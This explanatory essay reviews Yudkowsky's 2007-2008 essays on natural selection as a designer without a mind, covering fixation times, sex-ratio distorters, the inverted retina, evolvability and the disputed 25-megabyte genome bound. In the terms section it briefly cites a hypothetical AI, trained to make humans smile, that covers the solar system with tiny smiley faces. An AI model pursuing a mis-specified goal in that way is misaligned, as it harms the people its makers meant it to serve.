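# Evolution as a Mindless Optimizer in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Essays of 2007 and 2008

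## What were these essays, and what does a reader need to know first?

In November 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, began publishing a series of essays about natural selection on the blog Overcoming Bias. He described evolution as a powerful designer without a mind, explained human desires as products of that process, and concluded that it would be hard to build a machine that cares about the things people care about. The core of the series took him five weeks. He added to it in the summer of 2008 and stated its conclusion most fully in January 2009. People still argue from these essays, and Less Wrong, the forum that now hosts them, lists posts from as recently as October 2025 that link to the first one.

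### The author and his readers

Overcoming Bias was Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute's blog about cognitive bias, the systematic mistakes that human minds tend to make. A reader who blogged as nameandnature (2008) described its purpose as self-help and social change. The reader named Yudkowsky as one of the main contributors and thought his posts worthwhile even for people who found his ideas about AI silly.

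Yudkowsky was a founder of the Singularity Institute, as The New Atlantis noted in its coverage of the institute's 2009 conference. Before these essays, he had written for years about what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI that aims to benefit people and keeps that aim as it becomes more capable. His technical document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) had a section on the "non-malicious mistake", in which an AI does harm without ill will.

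The essays on evolution grew out of this work almost by accident, as Yudkowsky explained in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007). He had planned a single post against people who believe they have found one simple utility function that would make a superintelligence safe. (A utility function scores possible outcomes, so that an agent can aim for the highest score; a superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any person.) He wanted a real example of how badly people misjudge what a simple criterion implies, and the strongest he knew came from biology. Before the mid-1960s, some biologists had expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group.

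A few hours into writing up that example, he noticed he had produced only introductory material about evolution. He cut it out, pasted it into a new post and called it *An Alien God*. Other posts split off in the same way, and the post he had scheduled for 1 November came out on 6 December.

Yudkowsky used the biology to support a conclusion about AI that he already held. He also hoped that some familiarity with evolution would help people rely less on human assumptions when they tried to picture a nonhuman "optimization process", his term for anything that reliably produces outcomes ranking high by some criterion, with or without a mind. These aims explain what he chose to include, but they aren't evidence against the biology.

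Not all of his readers had come for AI. One commenter on the December post wondered whether the blog had been more enjoyable when it was just about overcoming bias. When *Fake Utility Functions* finally appeared, another asked where all this was leading. Yudkowsky replied that he had no grand conclusion to spring on anyone, and that his main difficulty in discussing Friendly AI was getting people to understand the question. He saw a similar problem in biology. *An Alien God* opens with the biologist Jacques Monod's remark that everyone thinks they understand evolution. Yudkowsky repeated it in the abstract of a later chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, to warn that people decide too early that they understand AI.

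### The order of publication

In November 2007 Yudkowsky posted about once a day. The first posts are about how selection works and how badly people predict its results. Around the middle of the month he turned to brains and desires, especially in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he explains why selection on a single criterion left people with many separate desires. In later posts he considers what happens when someone gives a goal to a powerful process that lacks the rest of a person's values.

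Yudkowsky returned to the theme in June 2008 with "Optimization and the Singularity", which treats natural selection and human intelligence as two cases of one kind of process. Late that year he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how fast an AI could improve itself, and the book of their debate reprints the June essay. "Anthropomorphic Optimism", from August 2008, is about the habit of expecting nonhuman processes to reach conclusions that a person would like. "Value is Fragile", from January 2009, opens with a statement that, according to Yudkowsky, relied on more of his Overcoming Bias writing than any other.

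| Date | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov 2007 | *An Alien God* | Natural selection as a designer without a mind |
| 2 Nov 2007 | "The Wonder of Evolution" | Why it is surprising that selection works at all |
| 3 Nov 2007 | "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)" | The slowness of selection, in numbers |
| 4 Nov 2007 | "Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound" | Limits on what selection can build up |
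| 7 Nov 2007 | "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" | Biologists who expected animals to restrain themselves |
| 11 Nov 2007 | "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" | Why organisms do not aim at reproduction as such |
| 11 Nov 2007 | "Evolutionary Psychology" | Evolved causes and conscious motives |
| 13 Nov 2007 | "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" | Learning in brains compared with selection on genes |
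| 13 Nov 2007 | *Thou Art Godshatter* | The origin of many human desires in one criterion |
| 15 Nov 2007 | "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values" | Ends and means |
| 16 Nov 2007 | "Evolving to Extinction" | How selection can ruin a species |
| 17 Nov 2007 | "No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices" | What a process needs before it counts as evolution |
| 19 Nov 2007 | "Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You" | Selective breeding toward a human target |
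| 24 Nov 2007 | "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" | What a simple request leaves unstated |
| 6 Dec 2007 | *Fake Utility Functions* | Why one simple goal cannot stand in for human values |
| 23 June 2008 | "Optimization and the Singularity" | Selection and intelligence as optimizers |
| 4 Aug 2008 | *Anthropomorphic Optimism* | Wishful predictions about nonhuman processes |
| 29 Jan 2009 | *Value is Fragile* | What a future without human values would be worth |

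The dates come from the Less Wrong archive, which uses universal time, so some posts are dated a day later there than in Yudkowsky's own account.

Many people know the essays in a different order, from Yudkowsky's ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), which arranges 333 of his posts in twenty-six lettered sequences. Sequence L, *The Simple Math of Evolution*, holds most of the November essays on selection, from *An Alien God* to *Thou Art Godshatter*, and a few from other months. Its stated aim is to show the gap between human heredity, present-day biology and what people aspire to. Sequence M, *Fragile Purposes*, covers minds and goals in general. It includes the essays on wishes and on ends and means, and the June 2008 essay, retitled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

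The book's two sequences omit three of the November posts, those on selection's speed limit, proteins and DNA, and breeding for a target. The speed-limit post makes the strongest mathematical claim in the series, so the version of the argument in those sequences is somewhat easier to defend than the blog's.

### The terms

The rattlesnake's rattle, an example from *An Alien God*, illustrates several of the basic ideas. A gene variant is one of the forms a gene takes in a population. Suppose that one snake in ten carries a variant that makes its rattle slightly louder, and that predators avoid the louder snakes. Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences like this affect how many descendants organisms leave. If the louder snakes leave 3% more offspring on average, the variant's share rises from 10% to about 10.3% in one generation and, under the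 same conditions, to about 68% after a hundred (for simplicity, each snake has one copy of the gene).

A rattlesnake's rattle is an adaptation, a trait that exists because it increased reproduction among ancestors. Hikers who hear it also benefit, but that benefit does not explain why the rattle exists. Yudkowsky quotes the biologist George Williams, who observed that many non-biologists believe rattles grow on snakes for the sake of the people they warn. The definition depends only on past effects, so a human taste for sugar is an adaptation if it helped ancestors reproduce when calories were scarce, whatever its effect on people today.

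Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives who share them. The genes that matter here are those that vary within the population, as Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter*. *An Alien God*, the earlier essay, simplifies this when it says that siblings share half their genes. Across the whole genome they share far more, since even a human and a chimpanzee share 95%, by the figure in *Thou Art Godshatter*. If a woman carries a rare variant, her sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying it too, because both may have inherited it from the same parent.

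Yudkowsky describes a gene that leads an animal to give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. The brother has a one-half chance of carrying the same gene. If each unit adds equally to reproduction, copies of the gene gain an expected 1.5 units through the brother and lose 1 through the helper, so the gene spreads. If the brother gained only 1.5 units, the expected gain would be 0.75 and the gene would become less common. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the general rule that such a gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals, *b* is how much the recipient gains and *c* is how much the helper loses.

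The remaining terms concern minds. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants as a means to something else. A mother who drives her daughter to a doctor wants the drive only because it gets them there, but she wants her daughter to be well for its own sake. Something can be both kinds of value. A summary of *Rationality* gives truth as an example, since true beliefs are useful and finding things out is also satisfying in itself.

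In reinforcement learning, actions that were followed by a reward signal become more likely. An animal that finds an apple sweet will look for more apples, even if it doesn't know that sugar becomes fat or that fat helps it through the winter. Computers can learn the same way, with a number instead of sweetness as the reward signal.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. The word came into common use after the essays, but Yudkowsky had already described the problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He gave the hypothetical example of an AI trained to make humans smile. It might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well, and go on to cover the solar system with them.

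### Where the ideas came from

Yudkowsky drew most of his biology from others. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) argued that biologists should call a trait an adaptation only when the evidence requires it, and that benefits to a group seldom explain why a trait exists. Yudkowsky treats the book as a turning point, and in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* he labels the biologists who believed in self-restraining predators "pre-1966". Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) brought the same way of thinking to the general public, explaining evolution by the effects that genes have on their own frequency.

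To extend his account from genes to minds, Yudkowsky relied on Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a collection of adaptations. His title "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" comes from a phrase of theirs, which means that organisms carry out the behaviours that worked for their ancestors and do not calculate how to have the most descendants. The biology in the series is therefore largely textbook material, at least within one school of thought, and Yudkowsky's contribution was the use he made of it.

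### The argument in outline

The argument begins with the claim that natural selection has no mind. Variants that lead to more copies of themselves become more common, and no one guides the process to make its results wise or kind. Few biologists would dispute this. Yudkowsky complains that people repeat the claim but still picture a helpful spirit working to improve each species, a complaint he repeats in a later summary, *Evolution As Alien God*.

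He then turns to the organisms that selection produces, which do not themselves pursue inclusive genetic fitness. People enjoy sweets, music and sex with birth control, and according to *Thou Art Godshatter*, no human even had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

Yudkowsky then infers that human values are many and complex. In *Fake Utility Functions* he points out that a parent's love for a child and a man's love for a woman are separate, and that nobody derives either from the other or from some deeper goal. That human values are many and complex does not follow merely from the fact that people do not share natural selection's criterion, because a creature could also not share it and still want only one thing. Yudkowsky also has to show that evolution produced many wants in people and that no short formula covers them.

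His final claim is that a machine will not acquire these values unless someone works out how to give them to it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, he also rejected an AI that values "a bag of things" its programmers approve of, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. *Value is Fragile* argues that unless a goal system with a detailed inheritance from human morals shapes the future, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky could point to animals and people as evidence for his earlier claims, but this one is about machines that no one had yet built, and it depends on how their makers would give them goals.

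## In what sense is natural selection a designer without a mind?

Living things look designed. A rabbit's legs suit running, and a fox's jaws suit tearing. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky asks what sort of designer could have made both. A single benevolent God fits the evidence badly. A designer who made foxes good at catching rabbits and rabbits good at escaping foxes would have been working against itself, like someone who built a toaster oven with one part to carry electricity to the coils and another to keep it away from them. Darwin could not believe that a benevolent God had designed the ichneumon wasps, whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Yudkowsky jokes that the evidence favours many gods with conflicting plans, as in Hinduism or Shinto.

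The crowd of gods is fairly close to the biological explanation. Yudkowsky writes of "evolutions" in the plural, one for each interbreeding population. A variant of a rabbit gene competes only with other variants of that gene in other rabbits. A variant that makes rabbits faster becomes more common among rabbits, whatever this does to foxes. Variants that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes in the same way, and no process covers both species and settles the conflict.

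### The missing fairy

Yudkowsky thinks that many people accept all this but misunderstand the word "helpful". They know that helpful genes become more common, but they don't specify whom the genes help. In effect, they imagine an "Evolution Fairy" who looks over nature, decides what would be a good idea and promotes the genes for it. There is no such fairy, so a variant spreads only if its own effects lead to more copies of it in the next generation. This requirement rules out a great deal, which Yudkowsky considers a strength of the theory, because a theory that could explain a toaster oven as easily as a tree would explain nothing.

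Yudkowsky gives human taste as one example. An engineer would have built taste buds that respond to what the body needs, so that lettuce tasted delicious to anyone short of vitamins or close to obesity. Human ancestors instead passed on a simple love of calories, because calories were reliably scarce and nobody was planning for a time when food would be plentiful.

Elephants that live long enough wear out their last set of teeth and starve. Such an elephant will have no more calves, so a gene variant that let it die quickly or without pain would not reduce its reproduction. A person who wanted to spare the elephant could probably persuade a reluctant engineer with this point, but with natural selection there is, as Yudkowsky puts it, "no one to argue with". Because the variant would leave no more copies than its rivals, selection would not make it more common. This assumes that the starving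 elephant can no longer help its relatives either.

Yudkowsky traces the mistake to a habit from human politics, where people often decide what they want and then look for a justification that will satisfy whoever is in charge. An amateur biologist does the same when he thinks of a kinder elephant and then works out why it would do no harm to reproductive fitness. Even if every step of his reasoning is correct, his prediction fails because it starts from what he would like, which does not influence selection.

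The comparison with Azathoth is meant to break this habit. Azathoth is the "blind idiot God" at the centre of the universe in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Yudkowsky later explained his method, which is to have people who cannot stop picturing a helpful spirit ask what kind of god would have evolution's record. Such a god would need a million years to produce a complex new design, and would work against itself by shaping both rabbits and wolves. A reader who has Azathoth in mind is less likely to assume that selection looks after species, individuals, or people in particular. But a blind idiot god is still a character, and sounds malevolent. Yudkowsky's other comparison, with water flowing downhill, is less memorable but better conveys the indifference he has in mind.

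### How a mindless process can optimize

Unlike water flowing downhill, natural selection builds eyes, and *An Alien God* insists that it is much more than chance. Yudkowsky compares the theologians who believed in a Creator with people who once thought that mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts. He judges the theologians closer to the truth, because something did shape the mouse. Mutations are random, but which ones spread is not, and the effect accumulates over millions of years.

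He proposed a way to quantify this in October 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better and some way of counting them. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

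Suppose a protein switches on a gene by attaching to a stretch of ten DNA letters, and organisms reproduce better the more firmly it attaches. Each position can hold any of four letters, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible stretches. If a population ends up with the stretch ranked 1,024th from the top, the share of stretches ranked at least that high is 1,024 ÷ 1,048,576, or 1 in 1,024, and the score is 10 bits. Each extra bit halves that share, so if the population later reaches the best stretch, the score is 20 bits. The formula uses only ranks, so the last 10 bits count as much as the first 10 even if the protein attaches only slightly better.

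Nothing in the formula refers to a mind, so natural selection can qualify as an optimizer. The formula's weak point is the ranking, because anyone can look at an outcome, invent a ranking that puts it at the top and declare the process a powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky saw this danger and gave the example of a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. He thinks it is useful to call a process an optimizer when an observer can predict where it will end up without being able to predict the steps. Selection passes that test reasonably well. Any biologist would expect the surviving rabbits in a population hunted by foxes to be good at escaping, even though none could list the mutations that will occur over the next hundred thousand years.

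One reader of the essay pointed out that the measure also ignores the number of trials. Someone who drew about a thousand DNA stretches at random and kept the best would typically score about 10 bits, the same as an engineer who designed an equally good one in an afternoon. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a later discussion on Less Wrong, a defender replied that the measure already accounts for the resources used, since a system that spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing scores zero. But a system that succeeds slowly still scores the same as one that succeeds quickly. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the score by the resources used, which matters for natural selection because it is extremely slow.

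He also admitted that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. No one knows how many bits a rabbit's leg represents, for example, because no one can list all the possible legs. The measure therefore explains what it means to call selection an optimizer, but does little to show how strong it is.

### A gene that ruins its own population

If selection ranks outcomes at all, it ranks them by how well gene variants copy themselves compared with their rivals. *Evolving to Extinction* is about how far this can diverge from what is good for a species. Yudkowsky's first example is the sex ratio. Suppose every mother in one group has two sons and two daughters, while every mother in another has one son and three daughters. Counting only descendants through daughters, a mother in the first group has 8 grandchildren and 16 great-grandchildren, and a mother in the second has 12 and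 36. One male can father many young, so the second group grows much faster, and a designer who cared about the species would choose a sex ratio like the second group's.

Most species nevertheless produce the sexes in roughly equal numbers. Every child has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce each male has more children on average. In a population with one male for every ten females, a son has on average ten times as many children as a daughter, so a mother who bore only sons would have far more grandchildren than her neighbours. Variants that lead to more sons spread until the advantage is gone. (Strictly, parents end up spending equal effort on each sex, so if sons cost half as much to raise there would be twice as many.)

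A segregation distorter, a genetic element that gets into more than the usual half of an animal's sperm or eggs, does more damage. Yudkowsky's example, which may be unsound, is a distorter on the Y chromosome of some mice that causes carriers to father only sons. *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* describes a mouse distorter, the T-locus, that shows its effect in males with one distorting copy and one ordinary copy. A male has only one Y chromosome, so the T-locus cannot be the element Yudkowsky had in mind.

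Fruit flies provide a better example. A male fly has an X and a Y chromosome, and half his sperm normally carry the X and half the Y. Some X chromosomes carry a distorter that kills or disables the sperm with the Y. An ordinary male with twenty offspring passes his X to about ten of them, while a male with the distorter passes his to nearly all twenty, so nearly all are daughters. The distorter spreads at up to twice the usual rate while males become rare, and eventually many females find no mate. According to *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, natural distorters on sex chromosomes have caused laboratory colonies of fruit flies to collapse. In Washington State, a wild population of *Drosophila neotestacea* crashed after a distorter left it with only females.

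W. D. Hamilton predicted this outcome with a mathematical model. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* lists several known reasons why such crashes are not more common. Genes elsewhere in the genome can suppress the distorter, many distorters make their carriers less fertile or less healthy, and parents who produce the scarcer sex have an advantage. Mating habits may also help prevent crashes. In *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*, Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014) reasoned that distorters usually damage sperm production, so their carriers should do badly where females mate with several males and the sperm compete.

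None of these brakes requires any concern for the species. A suppressor gene spreads because its carriers have more young of the scarce sex, and it rescues the population as a side effect. If no suppressor arises in time, nothing else saves the population. The evidence for "evolving to extinction" has limits, since the fly crash involved one local population and its species survived. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know of a disease that had been observed evolving to extinction.

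### Is the backward retina bad design?

*An Alien God* uses the human eye to show that natural selection doesn't plan ahead. The light-sensitive cells lie at the back of the retina, so light has to pass through the nerve cells they connect to before reaching them. The nerve fibres have to leave through a hole in the retina, which creates the blind spot. Other animals have retinas that face the right way. Yudkowsky says that to an engineer the human arrangement "looks simply stupid". He explains that no single mutation could turn the whole retina around. A mutation that turned the light-sensitive cells without rewiring the nerves would leave the animal blind, even if it were a step towards a better eye.

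*Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (Franze, Grosche and colleagues, 2007), published six months before the essay, presented evidence that the tissue obstructs light less than it seems to. Müller cells are support cells that span the full thickness of the retina, about 150 micrometres. The team shone laser light through freshly dissected guinea pig eyes and saw a regular pattern of bright spots where light came through well. Reflected-light scans showed narrow tubes that scattered very little light, and dyes identified them as Müller cells.

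The cells also have the optical properties needed to guide light. Glass fibre holds light in because its core has a higher refractive index than the material around it. The stalks of the Müller cells had an index of about 1.380, compared with 1.358 for the nerve cells nearby. The team also held single living cells between the ends of two optical fibres and measured how much light passed from one fibre to the other. When they deliberately misaligned the fibres, a cell increased the amount by a factor of up to nine.

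Later work suggested that the cells do more than let light through. Science News' *Fiber optics in mammals’ eyes separate colors* reported that they send red and green light to the cones, which people use for colour vision by day, and let blue and violet light leak to the rods, which work in dim light. In SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina*, Erez Ribak and Amichai Labin, who built a computer model of the human retina, claimed that the retina developed its inverted shape to sharpen vision, and took that shape's presence in all vertebrates as a sign of efficiency. *Is our retina really upside down?* (Baden and Nilsson, 2022) also argues that the inverted layout has notable benefits, which evolution might never have exploited had it started with the opposite layout.

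These results count against "simply stupid", but they don't show that the layout is better than the alternative, because nobody has a vertebrate eye with a forward-facing retina to compare it with. The factor of nine compares light passing through a cell with light passing through fluid. Ribak and Labin also argue from the fact that all vertebrates share the layout, but this is weak evidence, because vertebrates would also share it if they had inherited it from one ancestor and could not change it. The layout also seems to have drawbacks. The Müller cells don't remove the blind spot. In the fovea, the small area that gives humans their sharpest vision, the nerve layers move aside and leave the light-sensitive cells uncovered, which would be strange if the layers did no harm.

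The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) argues that the tapetum, the reflective layer that makes a cat's eyes shine at night, is another compensation for the backward retina. The tapetum evolved separately dozens of times among vertebrates, but a mirror would help an eye in dim light whichever way the retina faced.

Yudkowsky's explanation of how the retina got stuck still holds, since it doesn't depend on how well the eye works now. Selection could not turn the retina around, so it improved the eye within the existing layout, possibly by a good deal. The example still illustrates that selection cannot accept a temporary loss for a later gain, but it is no longer a good example of plainly incompetent design.

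### Can a process without foresight prepare for the future?

Research on evolvability, the capacity of a population to produce useful heritable variation, suggests that selection may do better than stumble from one mutation to the next, even though evolution has no foresight. Richard Watson, a computer scientist, and Eörs Szathmáry, an evolutionary biologist, argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that the mathematics of evolution and learning have a good deal in common. A learning system can do well on new problems if they resemble ones it has met before, and they proposed that evolving populations can do something similar.

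As a simplified example, suppose that the best leg length for some animal has changed many times, but its left and right legs have always needed to match. Genes that make both legs develop together will tend to spread, because mutations in their carriers' offspring seldom produce legs of unequal length. If longer legs later become useful, a single mutation can lengthen both. The population responds quickly to a situation it has never faced, without any foresight. This works because the new situation shares a requirement with the old ones, that the legs match, and it would fail if the animal suddenly needed legs of different lengths.

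Not all biologists think that selection produced evolvability. In *The Frailty of Adaptive Hypotheses for the Origins of Organismal Complexity* (2007), the geneticist Michael Lynch objected that his colleagues were too ready to attribute such features to selection when mutation and chance might account for them. Explaining evolvability by selection also raises a problem of timing, because a benefit that will arrive in a thousand generations can't make a variant spread today.

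*Evolving to Extinction* describes a thought experiment in which selection destroys a species' ability to evolve. A sexual species acquires a gene complex that copies DNA perfectly. Most mutations are harmful, so carriers of the complex have healthier young. They can still pick up the rare good mutation by mating with animals that lack the complex. The complex therefore spreads to the whole population, and new mutations stop. Ten thousand years later, an ice age arrives and the species has no new variation with which to adapt.

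The thought experiment is compatible with the example of the legs. In both, a variant spreads because of its effects on the generations that carry it, and what happens afterwards depends on whether the future resembles the past. Yudkowsky's claim holds if "no foresight" means that a variant's later usefulness doesn't affect its present success. It doesn't follow that the variation available to selection is unaffected by the past.

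### "Deep atheism"

*An Alien God* is also about what attitude to take towards nature, and in 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named that attitude "deep atheism". Shallow atheism, in his terms, denies that a good God made the world, while deep atheism also withholds trust from much else, including nature, parents, institutions and intelligence itself. He cites Yudkowsky's examples of wasps and elephants as part of the case for deep atheism.

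Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this. If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists must be good in some way, even if nobody can see how. Without that God, there is no reason to expect what exists to be good. Someone who shakes a box of sand should not expect a sandcastle, because very few arrangements of sand are sandcastles. Yudkowsky thinks good arrangements of the world are similarly rare. Carlsmith notes that this depends on one's ethics, since nearly every arrangement of sand is fine for a person who cares only about avoiding suffering.

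He only partly shares the attitude he describes. He accepts the rule that people should not believe things because they are comforting, but says Yudkowsky mixes it with claims about how far particular things deserve trust, and that those claims need their own evidence. A person who follows the rule strictly may examine her parents or her society and find them fairly reliable. He also cites the writer Kaj Sotala's reply that constant vigilance takes time and effort, which the bare possibility of danger is not enough to justify.

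The biology in *An Alien God* supports distrust of natural selection itself, but not of everything it produced. Selection is not guided by concern for elephants, yet it produced elephants that look after their calves. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people, whose capacity for love and friendship came from the same process. A child can safely rely on her mother's love even though nothing loving produced it.

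## How slow and how limited is natural selection, in numbers?

The day after *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky published *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, where he claimed that natural selection is simple enough for people to calculate exactly how stupid it is. His formulas came from textbook population genetics, and they are about right for a single gene variant. A day later he calculated how much useful information selection can keep in a genome, but he discovered that his result was wrong when he tested it with a short computer program.

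### How long one variant takes to spread

Suppose that carriers of a new variant have on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. The number *s* is the selection coefficient, so *s* = 0.03 means 3% more offspring. If the variant spreads at all, the time it needs to reach fixation, the point at which the whole population carries it, is roughly

generations to fixation = 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

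where *N* is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula follows from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. A new variant starts in one individual, so the ratio starts at about 1 to *N*. It grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation and reaches about *N* to 1 when only one non-carrier remains. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of *N*², which takes about ln(*N*²) ÷ *s* = 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations.

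For a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, this gives 768 generations. Population size matters much less than the size of the advantage. Raising the population to 500,000 increases the time only to 875 generations. A 1% advantage in a population of a million, Yudkowsky's figure for humanity in hunter-gatherer times, takes 2,763 generations, or nearly 70,000 years at 25 years per generation.

The variant is also rare for much of this time. In the population of 100,000, only one individual in a hundred carries it after 230 generations. Yudkowsky compares this with a market economy, where a business that earns good returns can borrow money and attracts imitators. A gene variant can spread only through its carriers' offspring. He imagines Henry Ford having to build one car, sell it, buy parts for 1.01 cars, and so on until he reached a million.

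Most useful mutations never reach fixation. A new one has a chance of about 2*s*, a result Yudkowsky takes from a 1927 paper by J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics. A mutation with a 3% advantage (*s* = 0.03) therefore has about a 6% chance. The risk of losing it is greatest in the first few generations, when its few carriers may die young or happen not to pass it on.

The 2*s* comes from a short calculation, which assumes that the number of copies one copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for such counts, with mean 1 + *s*. If π is the chance that one copy founds a lasting line, the chance that the lines of all the copies it leaves die out is e^(−(1+*s*)π). This must equal 1 − π, the chance that the original copy founds no lasting line. When *s* is small, the solution is close to π = 2*s*. The result does not depend on population size, provided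 the population is large.

The same mutation can recur, but not often. With one copying error per 100 million DNA bases (the letters of the genetic code) and a population of a million, a given base mutates about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations. That is longer than the roughly 920 generations it then takes to spread.

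Yudkowsky's formula counts one copy of the gene per individual. Humans and most other animals are diploid, so they carry two copies each, and *N* individuals carry 2*N*. The textbook formula for diploids is 2 ln(2*N*) ÷ *s*, if each copy adds *s* to its carrier's fitness. This changes 768 generations to 814, and 2,763 to about 2,900.

The definition of *s* makes a bigger difference. If *s* is the advantage of having two copies, and one copy gives half of it, fixation takes twice as long and is half as likely. If one copy gives no advantage, a rare variant spreads far more slowly still, because almost all of its carriers have only one copy.

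### Variants that need each other

A gene variant's usefulness can depend on other genes, so one variant may have to spread before another is likely to. Yudkowsky describes a variant B that gives a 5% advantage only to animals that also have variant A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, that chance is 10%.

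In practice, B therefore cannot spread until A is common. An improved version of A may work only alongside B, in which case it cannot spread until B is common. If each step takes about a thousand generations, a complex adaptation with many steps can take several million years. An adaptation that evolves in one species also does not benefit others, so if snakes evolve a better venom, foxes do not acquire it.

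Variants that help independently of each other can spread at the same time, and the formula for one variant does not cover this case. How fast they can spread together depends on whether the species reproduces sexually. Suppose two useful mutations appear in different bacteria, which reproduce by copying themselves. Their descendants compete, and if one line displaces the other, the population loses a useful mutation until it arises again in the winning line. In a sexual species, a descendant of both original carriers can inherit both mutations.

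In the 1960s the geneticists James Crow and Motoo Kimura calculated the size of this effect. According to *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009), they found that the speed of evolution rises in proportion to population size in sexual species but levels off in asexual ones. In more recent calculations, the speed in asexual populations rises with the logarithm of population size, so growing from a thousand individuals to a million would only double it. Barton (2010) thought it most likely that sex evolved and persists because it generates the variation that selection acts on.

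Much of the variation that selection uses also exists already. With a 3% advantage, a variant that one animal in ten carries, like the louder rattle in the earlier example, needs only about 150 generations to reach nine in ten, and it has already survived the risky early period. When many genes affect a trait such as height, small changes in the frequencies of their variants can shift the average a long way before any single variant reaches fixation. So 768 generations is a good estimate for one new mutation, but not of how fast a population can change.

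### Twenty-five megabytes

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* is about harmful mutations, which are far more common than useful ones. In a stable population, selection has to remove them as fast as copying errors create them. A mutation that stops an embryo developing disappears at once, with one death, while a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 may spread to 10,000 individuals before it kills any. In both cases, each new mutation eventually causes about one death, a rule known as "one mutation, one death". Yudkowsky inferred that a barely useful stretch of DNA takes as much selection to protect as a vital one of the same length.

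He then asked how much selection a species can sustain. If two parents have sixteen children and two of the children survive to reproduce, selection has kept one in eight. He counted this as 3 bits, one for each halving. For mammals he thought 1 bit was about right, as when two children out of four survive. He concluded that the gene pool of a mammal species can gain at most 1 bit of information per generation, and that this limit covers all the variants under selection combined.

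With one copying error per 100 million bases, a genome with 100 million meaningful bases would pick up about one harmful mutation each time it was copied. Yudkowsky took this to be all that 1 bit of selection could remove. Each base is one of four letters, which makes 2 bits, and a byte is 8 bits, so

10⁸ bases × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 25 million bytes, or 25 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. On this calculation, at most a thirtieth of them could matter, and the rest would have to be "junk", DNA whose exact sequence makes no difference to the organism. Yudkowsky noted that the 20,000 to 25,000 human genes that code for proteins would fit easily within that limit. In the comments he added that the brain's core learning algorithms would have to fit too.

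The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that genomes could hold far more than 100 million meaningful bases, despite copying errors, if they used something like an error-correcting code. Engineers use these codes to protect data, adding redundant symbols so that a damaged message can still be read correctly. Aaronson thought real genomes were unlikely to work this way, and Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not discovered such codes.

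### One death can remove many mutations

Another reader pointed Yudkowsky to a paper by the Cambridge physicist David MacKay, who had found a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. Yudkowsky called its logic "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a program to test it. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, whose genes were a random mix of the parents', and the better half of all the children survived. Yudkowsky's own argument implied that, with a 0.1 chance of mutation at each position in the genome, the population would keep about 10 positions intact, but it kept 20.

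Wei Dai, a computer engineer who read the blog, rewrote the program to run faster. He simulated 1,000 individuals with 1,000 positions each, at mutation rates from 0.03 to 0.14. The number of intact positions varied with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate roughly quadrupled the number. Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would double. Yudkowsky wondered whether 300 generations were enough for the numbers to settle. Wei Dai ran the program again for 5,000 generations and got much the same result. At a mutation rate of 0.005, the population kept about 947 of the 1,000 positions.

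A later commenter switched off sexual reproduction in the simulation. The population then kept about 6 positions at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. The number roughly doubled each time the rate halved, so Yudkowsky's reasoning works fairly well for organisms that clone themselves, but it fails for mammals, which he was writing about.

LessWrong later published a correction explaining that even if removing each mutation requires a death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that die tend to carry the most.

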